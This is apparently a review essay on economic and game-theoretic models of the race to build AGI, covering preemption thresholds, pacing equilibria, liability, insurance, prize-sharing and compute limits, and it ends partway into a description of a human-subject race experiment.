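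The models also show that fear of death does not guarantee caution. Polborn found that if a slight technical advantage almost certainly decides the winner, every player chooses the fewest possible restrictions, even if victory is worth very little to them compared with survival. He recalls Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who feared in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending mankind. Later he was willing to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the project continued after calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls this precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right theory. AI lab leaders who judge the risk small enough to accept face the same difficulty, and the science they rely on is less settled.

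### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, contains the most pessimistic of these models. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind but also applies the argument to companies. In his model, two players can each deploy an AGI whenever they like. The prize, V, changes over time, and both players judge a gamble by its average result. Whoever deploys first becomes the leader and pays an investment cost, I, while the other becomes the follower.

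With probability π the AGI is aligned. The follower then gets a share S of the prize and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π the AGI is misaligned, and each player suffers a loss of D. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − π)D, the expected loss from a catastrophe, appears in both payoffs. When Tan sets them equal to find the point at which a player is indifferent, this term cancels out, and the result is the preemption threshold:

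V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe does not appear in it. A player who wanted to know whether deployment was worthwhile at all would compare the leader's payoff with 0 instead. That comparison gives the survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the investment is 10, the loser gets no share, the chance of alignment is 80 percent and the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 500. The preemption threshold is 10/0.8, or 12.5. The expected loss from a catastrophe is 100, so the survival threshold is 110/0.8, or 137.5. A lab deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5, although it can expect a net gain only above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. At a prize of 50, the leader can expect to lose 70 and the follower 100. Both would prefer that nobody deploy, but each would rather be the leader than the follower.

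If D doubles to 1,000, the survival threshold rises to 262.5 and the preemption threshold stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) restates the same payoffs and notes that when the loser gets no share, the region exists for any expected damage above zero.

Tan also calculates when a planner who cares about both players would deploy. The planner counts the loss once for each player, so with D at 500 the planner's threshold is 262.5. Even a lab that resisted the pressure to be first and waited for 137.5 would deploy too early by this standard. The planner ignores everyone outside the race, and the right threshold would be far higher if it counted the losses of eight billion other people.

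The expected losses cancel only if both labs are equally safe. If a lab thinks its rival is less careful, the savior premium remains, which is D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of alignment. Suppose a lab believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent. If it deploys a worthless system, it expects to lose 100 from a catastrophe and 10 on the investment. If it lets the rival deploy, it expects to lose 150, so it deploys the worthless system.

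In this example, the lab only needs to think it is a little more than 2 percentage points safer than its rival to do so. If D were 1,000, a little more than 1 point would be enough. The labs that take the danger most seriously are then the most eager to deploy first, if they also think they are the safest. If both labs think they are the safer one, both rush.

Tan uses the cancellation to predict the effect of warning shots, limited disasters that some people hope will frighten the racers into cooperating. Tan expects a warning shot to help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability or a shared prize. The accident might convince both labs that D is larger than they thought, but D has no effect on the preemption threshold. With a savior premium, the accident would even speed up the race.

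### Whether the size of the catastrophe really cancels

The follower's payoff includes the full risk of catastrophe because Tan assumes that if one lab holds back, the other deploys. If the rival might also hold back, a waiting lab's expected loss is (1 − π)D multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys, since there is no loss if neither does. With the other numbers unchanged, a lab choosing once between deploying and waiting deploys when the prize exceeds these amounts.

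| Chance that the rival deploys if the lab waits | Threshold if D is 500 | Threshold if D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 137.5 | 262.5 |

The catastrophe cancels out of a lab's decision only if the rival is certain to deploy. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will wait doubles the threshold when D is 500 and triples it when D is 1,000. If there is any chance that the rival will wait, a larger catastrophe makes a lab more cautious, and a warning shot can work by changing what the labs believe about D. That chance also weakens the savior premium. A lab that thinks it is 80 percent safe and its rival 70 percent safe deploys a worthless system only if it thinks the rival is more than about 73 percent likely to deploy.

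The same assumption separates Tan's model from one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built at RAND, an American policy research organization. In their model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the expected cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they describe players who have not yet started to race, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. This reasonably describes how many leaders talk, but it is a claim about what rivals will do, which the mathematics cannot establish. Even after a race has begun, a lab still has many chances to wait a few weeks and see whether its competitor does the same. Fudenberg and Koh show that rational firms stop when the risk is high enough and each can see immediately that the other has stopped.

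A lab that races may also make its rivals more likely to race, as *Against racing to AGI* argues. If so, a lab that deploys because it is sure its rival will deploy has partly caused the behavior it fears. The paper also argues that advocates of racing may be overestimating the benefits of winning.

Tan allows that the leading lab can ignore the preemption threshold and wait for the survival threshold in one case, when reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. He expects this to change when the labs get close to AGI. A lab that learns its rival is about to deploy may then rush out an unsafe system of its own. Knowledge is similarly harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*, where learning that the race is close makes everyone less careful.

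Tan's treatment of time also matters. In his model, the chance of alignment rises with the length of safety research, so waiting ought to be valuable. But when he compares the leader's payoff with the follower's, he gives both the same chance of alignment, as if both would deploy at the same moment. In reality, a lab that steps back leaves the launch to a rival that may need more time. If the rival's later launch had a 90 percent chance of alignment instead of 80, waiting would carry an expected loss of 50 instead of 100, and the lab would deploy only if the prize exceeded 75. If D were 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 137.5, so the size of the catastrophe again affects the decision, even though the rival is certain to deploy.

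The further behind a rival is, the more safety a lab can gain by delaying. By Tan's learning curve, labs that needed five years of research to reach an 80 percent chance of alignment would need about two more to reach 90 percent. A lab with a three-month lead could use it to raise the chance only from 80 to about 81.5 percent. If D is 500, that gain raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to about 22, so a lab in a close race has little reason to wait unless its rival also waits. But a D of 500 is only 50 times the investment, which is surely too small for extinction. If D were 5,000 times the investment, the same three months would raise the threshold to nearly 980.

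Waiting matters more in other models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety advances steadily whatever the firms do, and in some equilibria a firm that has moved too far ahead of safety pauses. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may even wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. A company has this selfish reason to let a rival go first only if it expects to survive the rival's experiment.

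## Models in which self-interested companies slow down

In Tan's model, each lab assumes that if it holds back, its rival will deploy an AGI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, drops this assumption. In its model, two firms that care only about profit can speed up or slow down at any moment, and each immediately sees what the other does. Under some conditions, both keep to a safe pace without any law or agreement.

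### Racing and pacing

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, the fastest it can develop. Its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold represents how much capability people know how to handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a second firm just behind does not increase it.

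A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate β. When both firms develop at full speed, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β, which is positive because α is larger than β.

A firm with the racing strategy always develops at full speed. A firm with the pacing strategy adjusts its speed to its rival and to the threshold. If the two firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then rise with it at speed g. If they are level but a little above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the firm ahead chooses the best moment to stop and wait. A firm that breaks away from a shared pace gains no lead, because its rival starts racing as soon as it falls behind.

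### When both firms gain by pacing

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at a rate r. Two level firms start on the threshold. For each dollar of yearly profit they have at the start, their future profits are worth:

- Racing together: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))
- Pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing makes profits grow faster but exposes them to the hazard. Pacing is worth more if the second denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

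λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. If the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed and profits grow by 10 percent a year when the firms race, profits grow by 5 percent a year when they pace. The firms then gain by pacing together if the hazard is above 5 percent a year.

In the full model, the hazard can rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore uses an effective hazard, which is the constant rate at which endless racing would be worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

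In the model, profit alone can lead firms to accept considerable danger. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, both firms prefer to race, although racing brings a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years. If racing made profits grow by 40 percent a year, as it might in a young industry, the cutoff would be a hazard of 20 percent a year. But the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Leaders who also cared about their own lives, or anyone else's, would want to pace at a lower hazard.

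### Three ranges of risk

That both firms would gain by pacing does not mean that they will pace. What they do in equilibrium depends on two cutoffs:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition for a joint gain. A firm that races forever gets at least what it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does. If that is more than it would get from pacing, nothing can keep it at the slower pace.

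The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses as much of its own progress as it would if both firms slowed down, but suffers no less from its rival's. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α and the firm is ahead, since it can then remove the danger until its rival catches up.

The following examples assume a discount rate of 15 percent, an α of 30 percent and a β of 20 percent, which put the cutoffs at 5 and 15 percent a year. The values are multiples of a firm's initial yearly profit.

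| Hazard while racing | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 8% a year | 7.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% a year | 4 | 10 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 8 percent, the game resembles a stag hunt, in which each firm holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. Evidence that raised the firms' estimates of the hazard from 3 to 8 percent would therefore make restraint possible but would not guarantee it. The evidence would have to convince both firms, because a firm that still put the hazard at 3 percent would rather race.

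Even in the upper ranges, firms that start far above the safety threshold may never return to it, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and the firms give up growth while they wait. At a hazard of 8 percent, the two firms in the example would pause together if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years, and would otherwise race forever. By this reasoning, the longer real labs run ahead of safety research, the harder it is for them to stop.

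Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 6 percent. Patience also helps when the hazard rises over time, since patient firms give more weight to later dangers.

All these results depend on a threshold that both firms can see and that rises regardless of what they do. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for real AI systems. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, a pause would also slow the threshold's rise. The model also includes only two firms, and among five labs, a single one that kept racing could determine the hazard for all of them.

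### Hidden models

Labs often use a new AI system internally before they release it, so a rival may not know how far they have got. In a second version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its system. A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival stays at half speed gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. Once the rival notices, it races too, but it can go no faster than the cheater, so it never closes the gap. The cheater earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

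If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest lag that allows pacing is about six months at a hazard of 5.5 percent a year, one year at 6 percent and three years at 8 percent. Firms never pace below the lower cutoff, and above the upper cutoff they can pace however long the lag. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator. This is an outside assessor with lasting access to a lab's staff and unreleased models.

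In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a harder kind of restraint, in which a firm that stops can never start again. A rival learns of the stop only after a random delay, and until then the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, endless racing is an equilibrium and disaster is certain. The delay needed for this is longer when the technology is more dangerous. In one example, with a hazard of 1 a year (a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year), endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 years. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, the threshold is 7 years.

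Firms may also suspect that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In the example with a hazard of 1 a year, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. The effect of better monitoring is then surprising:

- If news of a stop takes three years on average, rational firms can agree on a date and stop together. Waiting to see whether the other really stopped would mean racing on through years of danger.
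- If it takes one year, waiting for confirmation is cheap enough to be tempting. Each firm waits for the other, and every equilibrium is an endless race.
- If it takes three months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow. Endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, even if a larger one would make them better. The example assumes a far higher hazard than most people would suggest for AI, so the delays themselves mean little.

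### Knowing a rival's strength

Openness looked less beneficial in earlier models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, for instance, teams often take more risks when they know how close the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this depends on how much luck matters. In their model, two states each choose a level of safety once, and the stronger performer is likely but not certain to win. States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut safety to get ahead if they are close.

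If small leads are decisive, the second effect can be stronger, which makes public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge, but if luck matters more, public knowledge is safer. In one set of calculations, public knowledge became more dangerous once a state in an even race could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent by giving up a tenth of full safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite program until Sputnik went up in October 1957, then hurried its own program and launched a satellite four months later. Ignorance sped up the building of long-range missiles, because American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 they learned that the United States had 40 and the Soviets only 4. These cases illustrate the argument but are a weak test of it, because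 many other things influenced both programs.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose in every period whether to deploy a risky technology now or learn more first. The states have different levels of knowledge, and each can see how much the other knows. The paper finds that a more dangerous technology can lead to a safer race. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back in equilibrium, and above 20 percent the leader can too.

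For the same reason, making a technology slightly safer can raise the total risk, because states then deploy it sooner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly finds that a lower hazard at any given distance above the safety threshold favors racing, although faster progress of the threshold itself favors pacing. Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be less dangerous than one with a wider gap. If enmity is high and the trailing state still has a fair chance of success, it gambles on a technology it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can compete more safely.

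These findings differ from the case for openness in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* largely because the players can do different things with what they learn. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose only once, whereas firms that pace can respond when a rival speeds up. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can also respond to each other, but a successful deployment ends the contest, so the loser cannot punish the winner afterwards. A lab could therefore help sustain restraint by proving that it has slowed down, but make the race more dangerous by announcing that it has almost caught up.

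### Why Tan reaches the opposite conclusion

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the simplest model in which fear of the risk can restrain the players. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same approach, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer c, the expected harm from a hastily built AGI.

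Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. One country's average payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 44 − c |
| Country accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If its rival is careful, a company that accelerates gains 16 and loses c. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is smaller than the gain and a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game, when c is larger.

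Tan's result appears in the right-hand column. If the rival accelerates, a country bears c whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 16 no matter how large c is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains the same result. If a firm is level with a rival that will race no matter what, slowing down makes the rival the leader without reducing the hazard. The firm loses profit and gains no safety, so the size of the danger does not affect its choice.

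Belief in the danger can lead a firm to slow down in two cases. In the first, its rival would respond by slowing down too, so the firm is choosing between both racing, which is dangerous, and both slowing down, which is not. In the second, the firm can reduce the danger by itself, as a leader can while its rival catches up. Tan's comparison excludes both cases because the rival deploys regardless of what the waiting lab does, and the rival's system is just as likely to be misaligned.

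The second possibility would also change the game between the two countries. Abraham and colleagues assume that one hasty country creates as much danger as two, but acknowledge that the results could change if two were more dangerous. In the example, if a second hasty country added more than 16 to the expected harm, a careful country would do better to stay careful even if its rival accelerated.

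Tan's assumptions may fit the end of the race better than the years before it. If a single deployment of AGI would decide the race, a lab that learned of it afterwards could not usefully respond.

Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn something from their progress in the meantime. Suppose c is 10, so that if AGI arrives, a country with a careful rival gets 6 more by accelerating than by being careful. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, both countries being careful is an equilibrium as long as a careful country earns at least 0.67 more per round than it would by accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 6 more per round. Restraint that depends on present earnings becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Companies may not meet this condition even at the start,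 since a lab that releases better models sooner usually earns more.

The results also depend on which moves a model allows. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round game between the United States and China in which sabotage is possible. Cooperation gives the highest growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Companies have far less scope for sabotage than states, and courts can punish them for it, so this result is a weaker objection to restraint among labs than between governments.

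## Changing the payoffs through liability, shared prizes and common rules

Liability, shared prizes and common rules could all make racing less attractive to a lab. In November 2026, the economist Gan built a model that roughly quantifies most of these changes, so they can be compared.

### How Gan's model works

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centers and electricity) among serving customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes AI stronger. Safety research gets 5 percent, capability research gets a share that the lab picks once and keeps throughout, and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

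Safety knowledge builds up steadily, and a year's worth cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. The hazard comes both from running a model of a given capability and from training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows. Delay means that labs know more when they reach each level, but also that they spend longer exposed to the danger there. If time brought no safety knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development.

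If any lab causes a catastrophic failure or a loss of control, every lab loses what it has at stake. If neither happens, each lab keeps its business and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

Suppose that three evenly matched labs each put half their compute into capability research and that the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one lab alone accepts a month's delay, the chance of survival rises from 25 to about 25.7 percent. But its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, and any benefits reach it a month later. These losses cancel the gain. If all three labs accept the delay, the chance of survival rises to about 27.2 percent and nobody's odds of winning change, so together they benefit considerably.

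### What each change achieves

The table gives the results for three labs, except where it states another number.

| Change | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs compete | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One lab almost stops capability research | 35% at the other two | 20 months at the other two | 57% |
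| Every lab spends 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Only two labs compete | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Each lab bears all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the pace that is best for the labs jointly, and at that pace capability research almost stops. If every lab also spent 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk would fall further, from 5.8 to 4.1 percent. A milder rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by no more than a year would leave the risk at 47 percent.

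Labs race in this model because they want the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Gan asks how much of the gap between 75 and 6 percent is due to the contest for the prize. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap if it is done first, but only another 39 percent of the original gap if each lab already bears all the hazard it adds. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives any gain from speed three times as much weight as a lab that counts all of it would, so changing either cause has a large effect.

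When one lab almost stops, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would if the same limit bound all three. This may understate what one lab can do because, unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the labs in the model choose their pace once and cannot respond to each other.

Full publication would slow the labs as effectively as a common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring all of them closer to the danger. Each would then choose the slow pace. But real labs publish late and keep some findings secret, which restores part of the advantage of speed. Foreign rivals can also read whatever they publish.

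### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 percent and the 18 months are judgments from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The three companies also come from that example, as does an estimate that strict regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan used that estimate to set how much safety research achieves, which means much of the benefit of delay is assumed from the start.

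Gan also assumed that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, then adjusted the value of a head start until the labs in the model would choose to do so. The model therefore estimates how strong competition would have to be to make labs race this fast, but it is not evidence that competition makes real labs do so.

With a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest then closes 69 percent of the gap if it comes first and 20 percent if it comes second, or 44 percent on average. In some settings the calibration fails, because no value of a head start makes labs choose the 50 percent share:

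- A takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.
- The risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- A year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49 percent.
- More than about 79 percent of the hazard at full speed comes from running models and the rest from training stronger ones.

Labs still race in these settings. If a takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months and a head start is worth as much as before, they race even harder and put 95 percent of their compute into capability research. If the risk is below 11.8 percent, they put more than half of their compute into capability research even without a prize, because they are impatient and most of the risk falls on others. Sharing the prize would therefore do little to slow leaders who think the risk is 5 or 10 percent.

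### Liability and insurance

In Gan's model, perfect liability lowers the risk to 33 percent by making each lab bear the full cost of the hazard it adds for the others. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan studies how to impose such a cost. The shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out in his basic model, but a penalty that falls only on the lab that deploys does not.

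In the earlier example, with an investment of 10 and a loss of 500 to each player, a lab deployed once the prize exceeded 12.5. A penalty of 100 for deploying a misaligned AGI raises this threshold to 37.5, and a penalty of 500 raises it to 137.5. A penalty of 1,000 raises it to 262.5, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. Reaching that point takes a penalty of 2D, twice the loss to one player, because both players suffer. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller sums would still help.

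A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no court to collect the penalty, so Tan proposes that labs put up the money before deploying. A lab would place capital with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan thinks this would deter labs from taking even extinction-level risks, because the same alignment failures cause large and small disasters and a lab cannot tell beforehand which kind it might cause.

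Tan's formula does not quite fit this plan, because it assumes the lab loses its deposit only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. If misalignment kills everyone, losing the deposit makes no difference to the lab. The deposit is a stronger deterrent if the lab is certain to lose it for skipping the certificate. In the example, a deposit of 200 would then deter the lab as much as 1,000 does under the formula, though 200 is still 20 times the investment. But a lab with a certificate risks no money, so the plan works only if the certifiers can tell whether an AGI is safe. Tan also allows that a lab expecting total dominance may be willing to lose the deposit.

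Compulsory insurance is a more familiar way to put money at stake in advance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that the money alone would change much. Trout guesses that neither Altman nor Musk would act differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

Trout expects more from an insurer's power to inspect its customers and refuse them cover. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. Trout wants a law that requires only the few most advanced AI developers to carry insurance, of about $2 billion or more, against specific catastrophes. Ideally the labs would jointly own a specialized insurer, which would hold them all to the same minimum precautions. The law would also stop a lab from using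 a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since such a subsidiary would do little to restrain the lab. A broader law with coverage limits of about $100 million would achieve much less, because insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to learn about the risk from claims.

Insurers may refuse to take part. After talking to some of them, Trout expects a shortage of cover for sums much above $500 million, so the government might have to force insurers to pool the risk. Insurers would also have almost no past losses on which to base a price. Trout finds that they have priced nuclear accidents fairly well but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long COVID-19 lockdowns. Extinction is even harder to insure, because an insurer with a $2 billion policy would lose no more from it than from a $2 billion accident. Insurers could reduce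 that risk mainly by requiring precautions that also prevent smaller disasters.

### Sharing the prize

In Gan's model, dividing the prize equally would cut the risk from 75 to 12 percent, the same reduction as if speed had no effect on who won. Shrinking the prize to a third would cut the risk to 49 percent.

Partial sharing achieves less in Tan's model. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, the threshold for deployment rises only from 12.5 to 25, and a 40 percent share raises it to 62.5. The loser has to get about 48 percent for the threshold to reach 262.5. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the required share is to half. Even an equal split would not remove the savior premium, so a lab that thinks it is safer than its rival might still rush to deploy.

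Companies might agree to share the profits from AGI before anyone has won the race. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI firms to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. If the winner must give much of the prize away, companies lose less by not winning, so they have less reason to cut safety.

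For example, a team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6 without a clause. If all the teams have promised to donate half the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar it keeps, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.96. Its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.77 even though it gives half the prize away, because it is more likely to survive and collect the rest.

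Firms also have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. Suppose they must promise to donate the whole prize before anyone knows who will be ahead, and that μ, the range of capability, is 2. By the formula of Bova and colleagues, each of two firms with an enmity of 0.5 gains by signing if it values a donated dollar at more than 58 percent of a dollar it keeps. With an enmity of 1, the threshold falls to 29 percent for two firms and 7 percent for five. To keep firms from waiting for others to sign, the clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined.

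A windfall clause may be hard to enforce after the race, because a company that controlled superintelligence might be able to disrupt any court case against it. A rival that expects this will put little trust in the promise to share profits. If nobody knows how to make an AGI safe, the clause can only give people more time to find out. Giving away profits also doesn't share the power or fame of being first, which may matter more than money to some leaders.

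### Fewer labs

Governments could also reduce the number of competitors through mergers or licenses. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent, and by the same formula a single lab would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that having fewer firms is safer. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda suggested that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. Her team also found that a public AI project that put safety first could make private companies more cautious.

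In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, two rivals are often the most dangerous number, because a losing lab can also cause the catastrophe. A losing lab can also cause it in Gan's model, but fewer labs are safer there in every case calculated, from one lab to five. The risk from losing labs is therefore not enough on its own to make mergers dangerous.

The larger objection is that a single lab that built a controllable AGI would have no competitor to check its power. Trout cites a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, that "a world government dictatorship" could follow if one company gained a decisive lead and turned its economic dominance into political control. The lower the risk of losing control of AGI, the more weight this objection deserves. A merged lab might not be cautious either. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* points out that a country that merged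 its labs to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time. A common rule could slow development without leaving one company in charge.

### Limits on speed, and audits without them

A common rule could limit how labs use their compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that the American government require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for capability research. Companies would have to publish their safety research, so a lab that labeled capability work as safety research would have to share it with competitors. In Gan's model, a common limit of 5 percent on capability research lowers the risk to 40 percent even if safety spending stays the same.

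Other versions would let labs use only AI models at least nine months old for AI research, or would cap the risk each company may run, perhaps at 1 percent a month as judged by outside assessors. The AI Futures Project prefers a risk cap if governments can make it work. A fixed limit on compute provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. However, risk estimates depend on judgment, so companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Any version needs inspectors, because a lab that sped up in secret would still improve its odds of winning.

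In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord that promises safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race. An audit may change how carefully a lab works, but the lab still gains as much by reaching AGI a month before its rivals. Safer methods also make speed less dangerous and therefore more attractive. When every lab in the model raises its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of compute, they all put the remaining 75 percent into capability research.

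The risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent, a worthwhile reduction. Audits that instead made safety research a quarter more productive would cut the risk to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace, but the labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. These results apply to audits that leave each lab free to set its own pace. An auditor who could halt a lab's research when the risk was too high would be enforcing a speed limit like the one the AI Futures Project proposes.

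Labs that agreed among themselves to limit how fast they develop AI might violate competition law, under which many agreements between rivals are suspect. Gan argues for distinguishing agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting the former would be harmless.

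## Experiments and simulation exercises with human players

People in a race may be more fearful, more trusting or more careless than the players in a formal model. Some researchers therefore pay volunteers to play simple games with exact rules. Others run role-play exercises, in which people act as governments or companies in an imagined future.

### A race in which only the winner is at risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment with pairs of volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each volunteer ran an imaginary company competing with the other's for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one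 and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last.

Unsafe choices also paid better. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to the player with the most steps at the end or was shared if players tied. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

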